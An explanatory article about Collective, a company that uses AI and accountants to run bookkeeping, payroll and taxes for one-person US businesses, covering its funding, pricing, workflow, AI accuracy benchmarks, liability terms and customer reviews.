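# Collective's $100 million funding and how it runs the finances of one-person businesses

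## What Collective announced and what it sells

Collective is a San Francisco company that runs the finances of one-person businesses in the United States. For a monthly fee, it forms the customer's company and handles bookkeeping, invoicing, payroll and tax returns, using AI for much of the work. On 29 October 2026 it announced $100 million in funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Collective raises $100M to run the finances of one-person businesses*, reported that $40 million came from investors buying shares in a Series B, usually a startup's second large funding round. The other $60 million comes from the Customer Value Fund of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that also co-led the Series B. That fund pays for winning new customers and is repaid from the revenue they bring. Collective plans to spend the money on marketing and on new banking and insurance products.

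A one-person business has no employees other than its owner, though the owner may hire contractors. Freelance designers and independent consultants are typical. Collective calls this a "Business-of-One", while much of the trade uses the term "solopreneur". Collective's customers subscribe to a service that is closer to a small finance department than to the "AI-native financial operating system" described in its release (Collective, 2026). The company did not disclose its revenue or number of customers.

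### A year of paperwork for one owner

American employees can get by with almost no bookkeeping. Their employer withholds income tax and their share of Social Security and Medicare tax from each paycheck, and they file a return in spring. People who work for themselves also take on the employer's responsibilities.

A designer, for example, might leave her job in January to freelance. If she wants a company, she registers one with her state and gets a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. From then on she records every client payment and expense, and sorts the expenses into categories, because the category affects how much an expense reduces her tax. About once a month she should also reconcile her records, which means checking them against her bank and card statements until the two agree. She also sends invoices and chases the late ones.

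Her clients don't withhold tax from what they pay her, so four times a year, in April, June, September and the following January, she estimates what she owes and sends it to the IRS. In most states she makes a similar payment to the state. She may face a penalty if she pays too little, and any excess is cash she could have used. To estimate accurately, she needs accurate books. In spring she files her annual return, on which she calculates her profit for the year, and pays income tax and self-employment tax, the Social Security and Medicare tax that self-employed people owe on business profit.

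How much more she has to do depends on two choices that newcomers often confuse, because both sound like kinds of company.

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a legal structure under state law that separates the owner's assets from the business. If a client sues the company, the owner's house and savings are generally protected. Forming an LLC does not by itself change a sole owner's taxes. By default, the IRS treats the owner and the business as the same taxpayer, and the owner reports the profit on a personal return.

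An S corporation is a federal tax status that an LLC or an ordinary corporation can elect by filing a form with the IRS. The owner then takes part of the money as salary and part as profit. The tax saving that Collective advertises comes from the profit part, which is free of Social Security and Medicare tax. But the owner also becomes an employee of the business, which must run payroll, pay the owner a reasonable salary for the work, and file its own annual return, normally due a month before the owner's personal one.

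The same business can therefore be both an LLC and an S corporation. Collective sells an "LLC" plan and an "S Corp" plan, but a customer on the S Corp plan may well own an LLC. The plans differ in how the IRS taxes the business, and so in how much paperwork there is.

Owners have mostly handled all this with separate tools for bookkeeping, payroll and taxes, or by paying an accountant, as Stanciuc noted. Many combine the two, using QuickBooks for the books, Gusto for payroll, and a professional for the return. PYMNTS's *Collective’s AI Back Office Gives Solo Business Owners Time Back* (2026) also describes Collective's customers as people who would otherwise coordinate software and professional services themselves. That coordination is a chore, and a mistake in one task can carry into the next. If the designer files a personal purchase under business costs in March, the error passes into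 her June tax estimate and, unless somebody catches it, into her return the next spring.

Collective argues against the alternatives partly on price. In a March 2024 release, Collective (2024) contrasted its service with hours of do-it-yourself work and with local accountants, who it said are expensive and "often leave" owners "in the dark." In *Introducing Collective Accounting*, its chief executive, Hooman Radfar (2024), wrote that a traditional accounting firm often costs more than $10,000 a year. He gave no source for the figure, which fits a firm that handles everything. An owner who keeps her own books and pays a professional only for the annual return spends far less, though a fair comparison with Collective would include the value of her time.

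### From other companies' software to its own

Radfar founded the company with Ugur Kaner and Bugra Akcay, whom he met in 2018. He had earlier co-founded AddThis, which made marketing tools for websites and was later bought by Oracle, and had then invested in startups. Kaner and Akcay had also started businesses. Radfar (2020) writes in *Alone, but Together* that they had learned as immigrants to the United States how hard it was to build a small company, especially alone. The three began building the service in 2019 and launched it on 29 September 2020, with Radfar as chief executive, Kaner in charge of product and Akcay in charge of technology.

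Collective's original service relied heavily on people and on other companies' software. According to its launch release, customers got a dashboard that combined their banking information with access to QuickBooks and Gusto. Each customer also had a designated bookkeeper, tax adviser and relationship manager, all reachable by message. This team set up the S corporation, categorised transactions, reviewed the accounts every quarter, suggested changes to the owner's salary, and prepared the business and personal tax returns. Collective therefore already offered most of today's service in 2020, and the larger change since then has been in who owns the tools.

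In 2023, Collective offered a monthly plan at $299, with 15% off for customers who signed up for a year, and still provided payroll through Gusto (Coverager, *Collective raises $50 million*). That July, in *Collective Raises $50M to Become First AI-Powered Finance Platform Designed for Solopreneurs*, Radfar (2023) promised AI assistants for the company's staff and a new bookkeeping dashboard for customers.

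Collective launched the dashboard in March 2024 as part of Collective Accounting, its own accounting suite. Customers could send invoices, set automatic reminders for late payers, and accept cards or bank transfers. They could also see their cash flow and their profit and loss without opening another program. Language models sorted the expenses for the bookkeeping team. Radfar presented the launch as a step beyond a "one-stop shop to use third-party tools like QuickBooks and Gusto", and thanked "thousands of business owners" already using the service, a figure that is imprecise and now out of date.

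Collective wants to automate accounting, and it can read and change books kept in another company's software only as far as that software allows. This probably also explains its next step. Axios (2026) reported on 22 April that Collective was buying Open Ledger, a startup that made accounting software for other software companies to build into their products. Open Ledger's *Embedded Accounting in your platform fast* describes a system that combines financial data from several sources in a single ledger, so that a small business can do its accounting inside, say, its sales software instead of in QuickBooks. Pryce Adade-Yebesi and Ashtyn Bell started the company in 2024, according to Preqin's *Open Ledger, Inc*. The two sides did not disclose the price.

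Radfar (2026) announced the purchase in *Collective Welcomes Open Ledger* and wrote that Collective wanted to move from "a system of record" to "a system of action". The examples were software that sets aside the owner's quarterly taxes, forecasts cash flow, looks for savings and tells the owner what to do next. Radfar described these as the company's direction and gave no date for any of them. They would be a real change for the designer in the example, because accurate books let her see in June what she owes but don't set the money aside for her.

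On 22 July 2026 Collective added insurance, opening its Insurance Center to members in all 50 states. *Collective Launches Insurance Center, Expanding Its All-in-One Platform for the Self-Employed* (Radfar, 2026) names two partners, Coverdash and Solo Health, and Collective is not the insurer. Coverdash collects quotes from a range of insurers for general liability and other business cover. Owners can use it to buy a policy and manage certificates of insurance, which some clients ask for before they sign a contract. Solo Health provides the medical cover. Collective's *Health Insurance for Solopreneurs* explains that the owner's business sets up its own health plan through a captive, an insurer owned by those it insures. The plan gives access to a nationwide network of doctors and hospitals.

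Health cover fits with a payroll and tax service because whoever runs an S corporation's payroll has to know about any health premiums it pays for its owner. Those premiums generally count as part of the owner's wages for income tax. Collective automatically includes the monthly premium in its payroll and tax calculations. Radfar also said members get better prices than they would find alone, but the announcement includes no comparison of premiums to support that.

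### The two plans and their prices

Collective now sells two plans. Its *Pricing for Solopreneurs* lists an LLC plan for early-stage businesses at $199 a month, or $2,388 over a year, and an S Corp plan for owners who earn enough to benefit from the tax status at $349 a month, or $4,188 over a year. Both monthly prices still appeared beside Radfar's insurance announcement in the second half of November 2026, after the funding news.

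| Task | LLC plan ($199 a month) | S Corp plan ($349 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | A new company, or a review of an existing one | The same, plus the S corporation election (Form 2553) and registration as an employer |
| Books and invoices | Automated monthly bookkeeping, invoicing, monthly financial reports | The same |
| Quarterly taxes | State and federal estimates, reminders of deadlines | The same |
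| Payroll | Not included | Payroll for the owner and contractors, help with choosing a reasonable salary |
| Annual returns | Basic personal return | Business return (Form 1120-S); see below for the personal return |
| Help | AI assistant | AI assistant and a dedicated account manager |

Almost all of the extra $150 a month pays for work that S corporation status creates. An owner who has not made the election has no salary to set and no Form 1120-S to file, so the cheaper plan can leave both out. The S Corp plan is the closer match to what Collective sold for $299 a month in 2023, so the price for those customers has risen by $50 a month, or about 17%. Owners without the election can now buy a cheaper plan.

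The plans include estimates and reminders for quarterly taxes, so owners apparently still have to make the payments themselves. Customers who join months behind on their bookkeeping can pay extra for a catch-up service. The IRS normally requires the S Corp election form within about two and a half months of the start of the tax year in which the status will apply, and customers on the S Corp plan can pay extra for help with a late election.

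Whether the S Corp plan covers the owner's personal return is less clear. The plan nominally includes everything in the LLC plan, including a basic personal return, but Collective also lists individual returns among the S Corp add-ons and charges a separate annual fee for such packages. An S corporation owner needs a personal return every year because the business's profit is reported on it, so anyone comparing the $4,188 with an accountant's quote would need to know which returns Collective counts as basic.

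Collective also advertises its plans as "100% tax deductible". The owner can subtract the whole fee from her taxable profit, as with any ordinary business cost. If she pays tax at 30% on her last dollar of profit, the deduction saves her about $1,256 of the $4,188.

Collective describes its bookkeeping differently in two versions of *Pricing for Solopreneurs* that list the same prices. In one, it promises automated monthly bookkeeping "w/ accountant review" on both plans; in the other, it promises the bookkeeping without mentioning an accountant. Neither version is dated, so it is unclear whether Collective has added or dropped the review. A customer who wants an accountant to look at the books each month would have to ask.

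## How the work is divided between AI and people

At Collective, software first tries to categorise each transaction. Accountants handle the ones it can't place, and the owner handles any the accountants can't. For example, suppose the designer has joined the S Corp plan, and in February she pays $600 for a year of design software with her business credit card.

### From the card to the tax return

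She connects her bank and card accounts to Collective when she joins, and her transactions then arrive automatically. For each one, the bank feed usually includes only a date, an amount and a short description with the merchant's name. Collective's software immediately assigns the charge a provisional category. As Collective's *Why Your Books Need to Stay Clean* explains, this first category may not reflect corrections she made earlier for the same vendor.

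Shortly afterwards the software processes the charge properly. It compares the charge with past payments to the vendor, then confirms or replaces the category. The right one here is "Office Expenses & Software/Subscriptions", from a standard list that Collective's tax experts drew up for all customers. If the software can't determine a category, an accounting professional chooses one. If the accountant can't tell either, a task appears in the designer's dashboard, and she marks the charge as personal, changes the category or confirms it. The software takes her correction into account the next time that vendor appears. She can also change any other category from the current year, and Collective reviews each change, according to Collective's *What is transaction recategorization?*

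In this sequence, an accountant sees the $600 charge only if the software can't categorize it. If the software chooses the wrong category, the mistake goes through and somebody has to notice it later.

Each month, Collective reconciles the transactions in the feed with PDF statements from the bank. It collects the statements automatically where the bank allows it. Otherwise, the owner has to upload them before the 5th of the month, according to Collective's *Our partnership*. Reconciliation can reveal that the $600 charge is missing or appears twice, but not that it's in the wrong category, because a bank statement doesn't contain Collective's categories. Collective lists reconciliation as part of the "automated bookkeeping" on its LLC plan.

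An accountant gets another chance to spot the mistake in the monthly review. Collective says its experts review S Corp customers' financial reports and send them a reporting package every month. The experts are more likely to notice a $600 software bill filed under travel if they read the list of transactions than if they read only the monthly totals. Collective also asks the owner to look through her transactions each month. Descriptions of the LLC plan conflict, but on that plan she may be the only person who does.

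Once the charge is in the books, it lowers February's profit by $600 in the monthly report. Its effect on her quarterly tax payments depends on a choice she makes in Collective's estimate tool. If she chooses to base them on last year's tax, which generally protects her from underpayment penalties, the software bill doesn't affect what she pays until she files her return.

Her other option is to use this year's figures. Collective then projects her full-year profit from her profit so far, so $10,000 in the first quarter becomes about $40,000. If the software bill, which she pays once a year, cuts that first-quarter profit to $9,400, the projection falls by $2,400 to $37,600, as if she paid the bill every quarter. At a 30% tax rate, her April estimate is $180 lower, although a quarter of the true saving is only $45. The gap narrows over the year because each new estimate uses all the months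 so far. She is also prompted to check the projected profit and can enter a different figure.

The tool also needs information that isn't in her business books, so she enters her household's other income and the income tax already withheld from paychecks, including her own. Collective tells S Corp customers to copy their own withholding from their latest pay slip, although Collective runs their payroll. Collective never takes the tax payments from her account, so she pays the IRS and her state directly, then records each payment in the dashboard and uploads a receipt. If she forgets to record a payment, the next estimate will be too high.

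For the annual return, she uploads her last bank statement of the year, approves the year's financial reports and fills in a questionnaire about the business. Collective then prepares the business return and files it once she approves. It can't proceed with the return while any transactions are waiting for her review. Collective says the process usually takes four weeks if the books are complete, but longer if she asks for changes to the books after it has started, because Collective has to reconcile and review them again.

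The $600 is now part of the total expenses on the first page of Form 1120-S. Collective's *How to Read Your Business Tax Return Form 1120 S* explains that the remaining profit goes onto a K-1, a form that reports the owner's share, and from there onto her personal return. At a 30% tax rate, deducting the software bill has saved her $180.

### How software chooses a category

The simplest method is a written rule. In QuickBooks, users can create a "bank rule" that categorises matching transactions automatically, according to Intuit's *Categorize online bank transactions in QuickBooks Online*. The designer could write one that files every charge from Adobe under software. Rules are predictable and easy to check, but they work only for cases someone anticipated.

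Software can also look for patterns in past decisions. Intuit says QuickBooks suggests categories based on how the user categorised similar transactions before. Collective uses vendor history in much the same way. This requires a history, which new customers don't have. Truewind, another AI bookkeeping company, warns customers that its software may leave transactions uncategorised, especially in the first month (Tong, *How to Categorize Transactions*). At Collective, new S Corp customers go through categorisation with an accounting adviser, according to its *Onboarding Overview*. If the first payment to a vendor gets the wrong category and nobody notices, the software is likely to repeat the mistake with the next one.

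Because language models are trained on very large amounts of text, they can often classify a vendor that the customer has never paid before. In July 2023, Radfar told VentureBeat that Collective was using OpenAI's GPT-4 together with millions of entries that people had categorised by hand. He didn't explain how the two worked together. One common approach is to find similar past entries and give them to the model as examples. Collective's help page now refers only to "our system", so it is unclear which methods the company uses today.

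Even a very good model can't recover information that isn't in the bank feed. When Digits, an accounting software company, introduced a tool for reviewing transactions in 2023, it listed questions that come up between accountants and clients every month. A language model can answer one of them, "What is Figma?", because Figma is well-known design software. The others included what somebody had bought at Home Depot, a chain of home-improvement stores, and whether an expense was business or personal.

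For those two, the software would need to know what the customer bought and why. If the designer buys a shelf, the bank line looks the same whether she puts it in her studio or her bedroom. Vendor history can mislead the software, because after ten business purchases from a shop, it has good reason to treat the eleventh as business too. A receipt shows that she bought a shelf, but only she can say where it went. If she marks it as personal, Collective records the purchase as a shareholder distribution (money the owner has taken out of the business), which doesn't reduce her taxable profit. For costs that are partly personal and partly business, such as a home office, she has to fill in a reimbursement form every month.

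Transfers are also difficult, because one movement of money produces a line in each of two accounts. When the designer pays her card bill in March, $600 leaves her bank account and $600 reaches the card. Neither line is a new expense, because the books already include the software charge. If the bookkeeping software counts the payment as another expense, her deduction doubles to $1,200.

To prevent this, the software has to match the two lines, which may have different descriptions and dates a few days apart. Intuit says QuickBooks labels transactions it predicts are transfers or card payments and lets the user change the labels. Matching is much harder when one of the accounts isn't connected. If the designer moves $2,000 from her personal savings into the business, the software has only a record of a deposit, which could easily be a client's payment. If the deposit is recorded as income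 and nobody corrects it, she will pay tax on her own savings. A business loan can cause the same mistake, and Collective asks owners to report new loans so that their books are accurate.

### What the efficiency figures leave out

Collective's most specific claims about automation are more than three years old. In the July 2023 interview, Radfar said its internal tool "can reduce" the time spent on expense categorisation by 90% and on bank reconciliation by 70%. He also said these two tasks took up nearly 60–70% of manual bookkeeping. These figures imply that the tool could cut total bookkeeping time by 42% to 63%. A bookkeeper could then handle roughly 1.7 to 2.7 times as many customers, which is a large gain but much smaller than the 90% figure alone suggests.

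"Can reduce" may also describe a good case rather than an average. Radfar didn't say what sample the figures came from, how long the work took before, or whether they included time spent correcting the tool's mistakes. The figures also don't cover payroll, tax returns or customer support. But they date from the time of GPT-4, and models have improved so much since then that the savings could well be larger now.

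The role of the staff seems to have changed too. In 2023, Radfar said the tool turned bookkeepers "from authors to editors", which suggests that a person still looked over the software's work. In a March 2024 release carried by TMCnet (2024), Collective went further and said its language models ensured "error-free" books, but gave no error rate to support this. According to the current help page, accountants categorise only the transactions that the software can't. This saves more time than editing every entry, but it makes the software's undetected mistakes matter more. Independent tests of such software are a better guide than Collective's claims to how common those mistakes are.

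In the 2026 figure, reported by Stanciuc, Collective says it answers half of all support requests without a human. The figure doesn't show how many of those customers got a wrong answer, asked again or gave up. It also counts requests rather than hours, and AI probably handles the easier half, such as questions about deadlines. If those requests take a third as long as the others, automating them removes only a quarter of the support staff's work.

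The figure also doesn't measure the share of bookkeeping or tax preparation that AI does. A customer who never contacts support might still need an accountant to sort out her transactions and check her return.

### What Open Ledger adds

A ledger is the record from which accounting software produces its reports. It normally records each transaction in at least two places. The $600 bill, for example, increases both software expenses and what the business owes on its card. When the designer pays the card, the debt and her bank balance fall, while the expense stays the same. Correct entries therefore prevent the $600 from being deducted twice, but a person or software still has to recognise that the card payment repays a debt and isn't a new expense.

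Open Ledger built this kind of record for other software to use. An earlier Collective help page, *Quarterly tax estimates*, told customers to connect "Bookkeeping/Xero", which suggests Collective kept at least some customers' books in Xero, an outside accounting program. With its own ledger, Collective can decide what to store with each transaction and which programs may change it. The same record could hold a receipt, the reason for a category and the accountant's correction, and changing that record could update the monthly report and tax estimate together.

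Radfar wrote that buying Open Ledger gives Collective "more flexibility and capability" and lets it integrate more deeply across different kinds of work, but he didn't say which parts of Open Ledger's technology Collective would use. The acquisition also doesn't solve the problem of knowing why an owner bought something, such as a shelf, because even a better ledger doesn't contain those reasons.

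Radfar's larger aim is a "self-driving" back office, in which owners no longer have to think about quarterly taxes, categories or deadlines. For a simple business with regular vendors, the software can already import and categorise many transactions without help, and it calculates tax estimates from the results.

The designer's work on her quarterly taxes shows how much Collective still leaves to its customers. Some of that work looks easy to automate, especially copying a number from her pay slip. Setting money aside for her is harder, because Collective would need her permission to move it and somewhere to hold it. The banking products it plans to build with the new funding could provide both, though Collective hasn't said this is their purpose.

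Radfar also compared the future system to "a world-class CFO working 24/7". The current service is still a long way from that. A chief financial officer advises on matters such as whether the business can afford a large purchase, but Collective's onboarding guide lists financial advisory among the services that membership doesn't include, along with sales tax calculations and inventory tracking. Leaving such work out keeps customers' needs similar, which makes the remaining work easier to automate.

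### Why staffing matters to the business

Radfar said in the funding announcement that traditional accounting firms "scale by adding people," while Collective "scales with intelligence." A traditional firm normally needs about twice as many accountants to serve twice as many clients, so its wage bill grows along with its revenue.

In a GPT-3-era interview with Sacra, *Alex Lee, CEO of Truewind, on the potential of GPT-powered bookkeeping*, Lee suggested that AI might one day let a bookkeeper with five or ten clients handle 50, with a person still involved. Suppose a bookkeeper costs a firm $80,000 a year. With ten clients, that is $8,000 per client, nearly twice what Collective charges for a year of its S Corp plan. With 50 clients, it is $1,600, which leaves money for tax returns, support and marketing.

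If a bookkeeper can handle ten clients without AI, Radfar's 2023 figures imply a cost of about $3,000 to $4,600 per client with it, which is still most or all of Collective's annual fee. The actual cost is probably lower, since one-person businesses have simpler books than most companies and a bookkeeper could handle more than ten of them even without AI. But the example shows why modest time savings aren't enough at Collective's prices.

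In his October 2026 interview with PYMNTS, Radfar said AI has raised the company's bookkeeping capacity and changed how quickly it needs to add staff. This implies slower hiring, which fits his argument in Schwab Network's *Collective CEO Sees AI Fueling the Rise of the Solopreneur Economy* (2026) that AI moves workers to more valuable tasks rather than replacing them. Collective says it is growing 127% a year. If its customer numbers are growing that fast and each employee could serve only a fixed number of customers, it would have to more than double its staff every year.

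In 2023 Radfar argued that these savings would compound. Lower costs per customer would let Collective spend more on marketing than other firms could, and more customers would give it more data to improve its AI. The first claim follows if the savings are real, but the second is less certain. More examples help the AI label purchases from unusual vendors, but even with many examples from Home Depot, it can't tell from them what the designer bought there yesterday.

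Collective can also save staff time by passing work to its customers. Each transaction the designer has to explain and each tax payment she has to record saves Collective's employees work. Some of this is unavoidable, because only she has the answer. But staff hours per customer could fall because the AI improved or because owners were given more tasks in their dashboards, and customers pay the monthly fee largely to have fewer such tasks.

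## How accurate AI bookkeeping and tax work is, and who answers for errors

Collective doesn't appear to have published an audited error rate for its books or tax returns. It once described its books as "error-free", and its *Contact Us* promises guidance based on "real, accurate numbers", but it hasn't backed either description with a measurement. The nearest substitute is a few tests in which researchers and software companies gave general AI models accounting and tax work. Collective combines whatever models it uses with customer history, its own software and accountants, so its results could well be better than those below.

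### Sorting transactions and closing the books

AI does best at categorising transactions, which is also the task Collective hands over to AI most completely. DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 accounting tasks. ERP News reported in April 2026 that models were more than 90% accurate at classifying transactions and writing journal entries (the basic records in a ledger), but did much worse at closing the books for a month. Across all the tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.2%, according to DualEntry's finance chief, Woosung Chun. GPT-4, which Collective was using in 2023, scored 39.8%. Digits now treats human-level categorisation as something the leading models can do without special preparation. Both companies sell accounting software, so their claims need more independent support than they have.

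Scores above 90% can mean very different numbers of errors. If the designer has 60 transactions a month, software that is 90% accurate miscategorises 72 a year, while software that is 99% accurate miscategorises about seven. Many of those mistakes won't affect her tax, because her profit is the same whether a software bill is recorded as software or travel. But if a client lunch is recorded as travel, she could deduct too much, since a business can normally deduct only half the cost of meals.

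AI models still often fail at harder bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, such as reconciling accounts and posting bills, with eight attempts per task. Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, built the test with Ramp, a finance software company. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts, and 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model.

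Those scores would probably be much higher on the designer's books. Benchek and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that three earlier models had done badly on, and the companies in the test had more complicated accounts than a freelancer's. The models also couldn't ask questions, whereas Collective can ask the owner about a puzzling transaction. Stronger models have come out since the test appeared in July.

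*FinBalance* (2026) tested six AI models on 710 computer-generated sets of accounting documents. The models had to work out the entries and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a business owns and owes. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. This standard is strict, because a single wrong line makes the whole sheet count as wrong, but owners need something close to it when they use the books to prepare a tax return.

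### Calculating a tax return

In July 2025, Column Tax, which makes tax-filing software, tested whether AI models could calculate a federal personal tax return from complete information. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 fairly simple cases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns fully right.

The marking was strict. In one case Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax of $2,789 instead of $2,792 because it used the percentage rates rather than the lookup table that the IRS requires for smaller incomes. Allowing a $5 margin on each line raised Gemini's score to 52%. Other mistakes were more serious, such as misjudging whether a taxpayer qualified for a credit.

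Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran newer models on TaxCalcBench cases for the 2025 tax year. They compared several ways of using the same models, with these shares of returns fully right:

| Model | Working alone | With web search | Writing a program from the IRS forms | Program tested and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
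| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

Working alone, the new models did only a little better than the best model of 2025. Web search improved the results, probably in part because Congress had changed several tax rules for 2025. The largest gain came when a model turned the forms and instructions into a program, ran it on sample returns and fixed the mistakes before using it on the test cases. Once the program is correct, it does the calculation the same way every time.

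Commercial tax software already calculates taxes with programs that people wrote and tested, so a tax service has little reason to let a language model do the arithmetic. For Collective's customers, the larger risk is that the figures and facts used in the calculation are wrong.

*TaxLab*, from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, tests some of that earlier work with 55 invented cases, each reviewed by a certified public accountant (CPA). The AI gets an empty return, IRS guidance and only some of the facts. It must work out what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer specific questions. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked field right, in 64% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 most often reached the right final result, in 81.8% of cases.

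All these cases are personal returns, so they don't test Form 1120-S, the S corporation return. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) covers business tax, but its 193 questions involve research for large companies that few one-person businesses would ever need. The best of 18 models answered 49% of the questions fully correctly.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the designer rents a storage unit for her family's furniture and, starting in January, accidentally puts the $200 monthly charge on her business card. The software files the first charge under rent and does the same with the vendor's charges in February and March. Each monthly report understates her profit by $200, an error that is easy to overlook.

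By the end of March, the books contain $600 of false expenses. If she bases her quarterly payments on this year's figures, Collective's tool projects the error to $2,400 for the year. At a 30% tax rate, each payment is $180 too low. In the spring, the $2,400 goes onto Form 1120-S and reduces the profit on her personal return, so she underpays by $720. If the IRS finds the mistake, she owes the $720 with interest, and possibly a 20% penalty of $144.

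In January she could have fixed this by marking one charge as personal. By December somebody has to change twelve entries, and once she has filed, she also has to amend her returns.

The risk of an error grows with the length of a calculation, even when no mistake repeats. If a return takes 20 independent steps and each is right 98% of the time, the whole return will be right only about 67% of the time. In the 2025 test, Gemini got 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns, partly because a single early mistake often changed the lines after it, as Bock and colleagues found. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's errors clustered in values that depended on long chains of calculation.

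Bookkeeping errors can also build up, because each month starts from the previous month's balances. In 2025 Penrose Labs, a New York AI company, tested this with AccountingBench, in which models closed the books of a real software company for a year. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that after the first month the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human CPA's. Their accuracy declined over the year. Penrose doesn't seem to have published results for 2026 models, which may stay accurate for longer.

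### Which mistakes people catch

Review works best on obvious mistakes. Reconciliation reveals missing or duplicated payments, and an accountant who skims the month's transactions will probably question a $9,000 phone bill. A personal storage unit recorded as a business expense is harder to spot because the charge looks ordinary and is the same every month. To catch it, the accountant would need to know whether the furniture inside belongs to the owner or the business.

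An example from Benchek and colleagues shows how books can pass a check and still be wrong. A law firm had paid $23,500 to outside lawyers on a client's case. It listed the money among its own expenses instead of recording it as costs to recover from the client. The model compared two records of recoverable costs, found that both were zero, and reported that the accounts needed no adjustment. The records matched only because both left out the $23,500. The model also never opened the document that explained how to treat the fees.

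Whether a human reviewer would do better depends partly on experience. The accounting researchers Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's AI accounting software. Accountants who adopted AI supported 55% more clients a week, but CFO Dive reported that 62% of those surveyed were worried about errors. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence in an answer dropped, while junior staff tended to accept its answers even when it marked them as uncertain. Better software could make this problem worse by giving reviewers fewer reasons to stay alert. The study was first released in 2025, so the software it covered was older than today's.

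If Collective's software puts a transaction in the wrong category and doesn't flag it as uncertain, only the monthly review or the owner can catch the mistake. The owner has the least accounting experience of anyone involved, but she knows what the expense was for, such as whether a storage unit holds business or personal furniture.

### Who is liable for the return

The owner signs her tax return under penalty of perjury and is responsible to the IRS for its contents, no matter who prepares it. If the return understates her tax, she owes the difference plus interest. She may avoid an additional penalty if she gave a qualified professional complete information and relied on the professional's advice in good faith.

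Anyone who prepares tax returns for pay must get an identification number from the IRS and sign the returns, so a person remains answerable even if AI filled in every line. Under section 6694 of the federal tax code, a preparer who understates a customer's tax by taking a position without enough legal support can face a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee for the return, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of the fee.

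These penalties go to the government, so they don't compensate the customer. Preparers may also generally rely on the information they receive unless it looks wrong or incomplete, so a preparer who signed the designer's return without knowing about the furniture would probably face no penalty.

Section 7216 makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly use or disclose a customer's tax information for anything except preparing returns, unless the customer consents or a legal exception applies. The penalty is up to a year in prison. Collective (2024) promises in its terms of service to follow this rule and to ask for explicit written consent before any other use.

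The rule may restrict Radfar's plan to improve the company's AI with data from more customers. Collective's terms separately let it analyse "Usage Data" to improve its services. The designer's categorised transactions are used for both her monthly reports and her tax return, and Collective doesn't say whether the rule or the "Usage Data" term covers them.

### What Collective promises its customers

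Collective states at the foot of its website that its services are "not intended as tax, legal, or professional advice", though elsewhere on the site it offers customers a "team of advisors" and guidance on tax savings. The disclaimer doesn't release the preparers who sign returns from their duties, because those come from federal law. But it could make it harder for an owner to argue that she relied on professional advice.

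Collective's terms of service, last updated in November 2024 and still on its website in April 2026, leave most decisions to the owner. She decides whether to elect S corporation status and whether her salary is reasonable. She has to keep the receipts and check each return before signing it. She has to report mistakes in her monthly reports within 30 days, or Collective may be unable to correct them in time. If the IRS audits her, Collective offers general guidance but won't represent her.

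Collective promises to correct clerical, data entry and calculation mistakes in business returns it prepared, and to file an amended return on request. If its mistake leads to penalties or interest, it will reimburse the owner up to $10,000 once she proves she paid them, unless the mistake came from incomplete or inaccurate information she provided.

Collective's guarantee also excludes penalties and interest "related to individual shareholder filings", which could remove much of its value. An S corporation generally pays no federal income tax, so when a mistake on the business return leads to underpaid tax, the penalty usually applies to the owner's personal return. Read literally, the exclusion leaves the owner to pay that penalty. The guarantee could still cover penalties on the business, such as the one for filing Form 1120-S late, which is about $250 a month for a sole owner.

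Collective also limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is more. For someone on the S Corp plan at today's monthly price, the limit is $4,188. It is unclear from the terms how this limit fits with a guarantee of up to $10,000. Customers who don't opt out must take disputes to arbitration or small claims court and can't join a class action.

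One subscription can also involve several companies. Under the 2024 terms, Gusto provides payroll and Hurdlr powers the bookkeeping platform, although the purchase of Open Ledger may have changed the bookkeeping arrangement since. For personal returns, Collective refers customers to Taxfyle, which connects them with independent tax professionals. Collective says S Corp customers pay extra for a personal return, which is unclear from its price list. It accepts no responsibility for mistakes by Gusto or the outside preparers, so an owner may have to pursue them herself.

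### What customers report

G2, a site for reviews of business software and services, shows an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 from 67 customers on its *Collective Reviews* page. Of the first sixteen reviews on the page, ten gave four stars or more and six gave two and a half or fewer.

Satisfied customers mostly praised the staff. In September 2025, one said a staff member had solved a state unemployment tax problem that would have taken the customer hours. Others liked the S corporation setup and were relieved to have someone else keep their books.

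Slow replies were the most common complaint, and some satisfied customers made it too. A reviewer who gave 4.5 stars found it difficult to get answers in busy tax seasons, and a five-star reviewer advised people not to join at the start of tax season. In July 2025 an unhappy customer said replies took nearly four days on average, including for a request to fix a wrongly categorised transaction. Owners can now change categories themselves, which should prevent some of those requests.

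Fewer reviewers described errors in the work itself. One reported repeated bookkeeping mistakes over nearly three years and tax returns that Collective had to amend. Another, in February 2024, blamed a wrong quarterly estimate for a penalty of more than $3,000. The IRS charges that kind of penalty on the owner's personal return, so the $10,000 guarantee might well not cover it.

These reviews are weak evidence of how often Collective makes mistakes. Only sixty-seven people chose to write one, though Collective had already spoken of thousands of customers in 2024. Seven of the sixteen reviews date from three days in February 2025, and all seven gave at least four stars, which could mean that Collective had asked customers to post. None of the sixteen is from 2026, so they don't cover the latest software. Reviewers usually couldn't tell whether a person or a program had made a mistake. They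 also couldn't report mistakes they never noticed, as might happen if Collective recorded the designer's storage unit as rent and the IRS never asked about it.

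## Where the S corporation tax saving comes from and what reduces it

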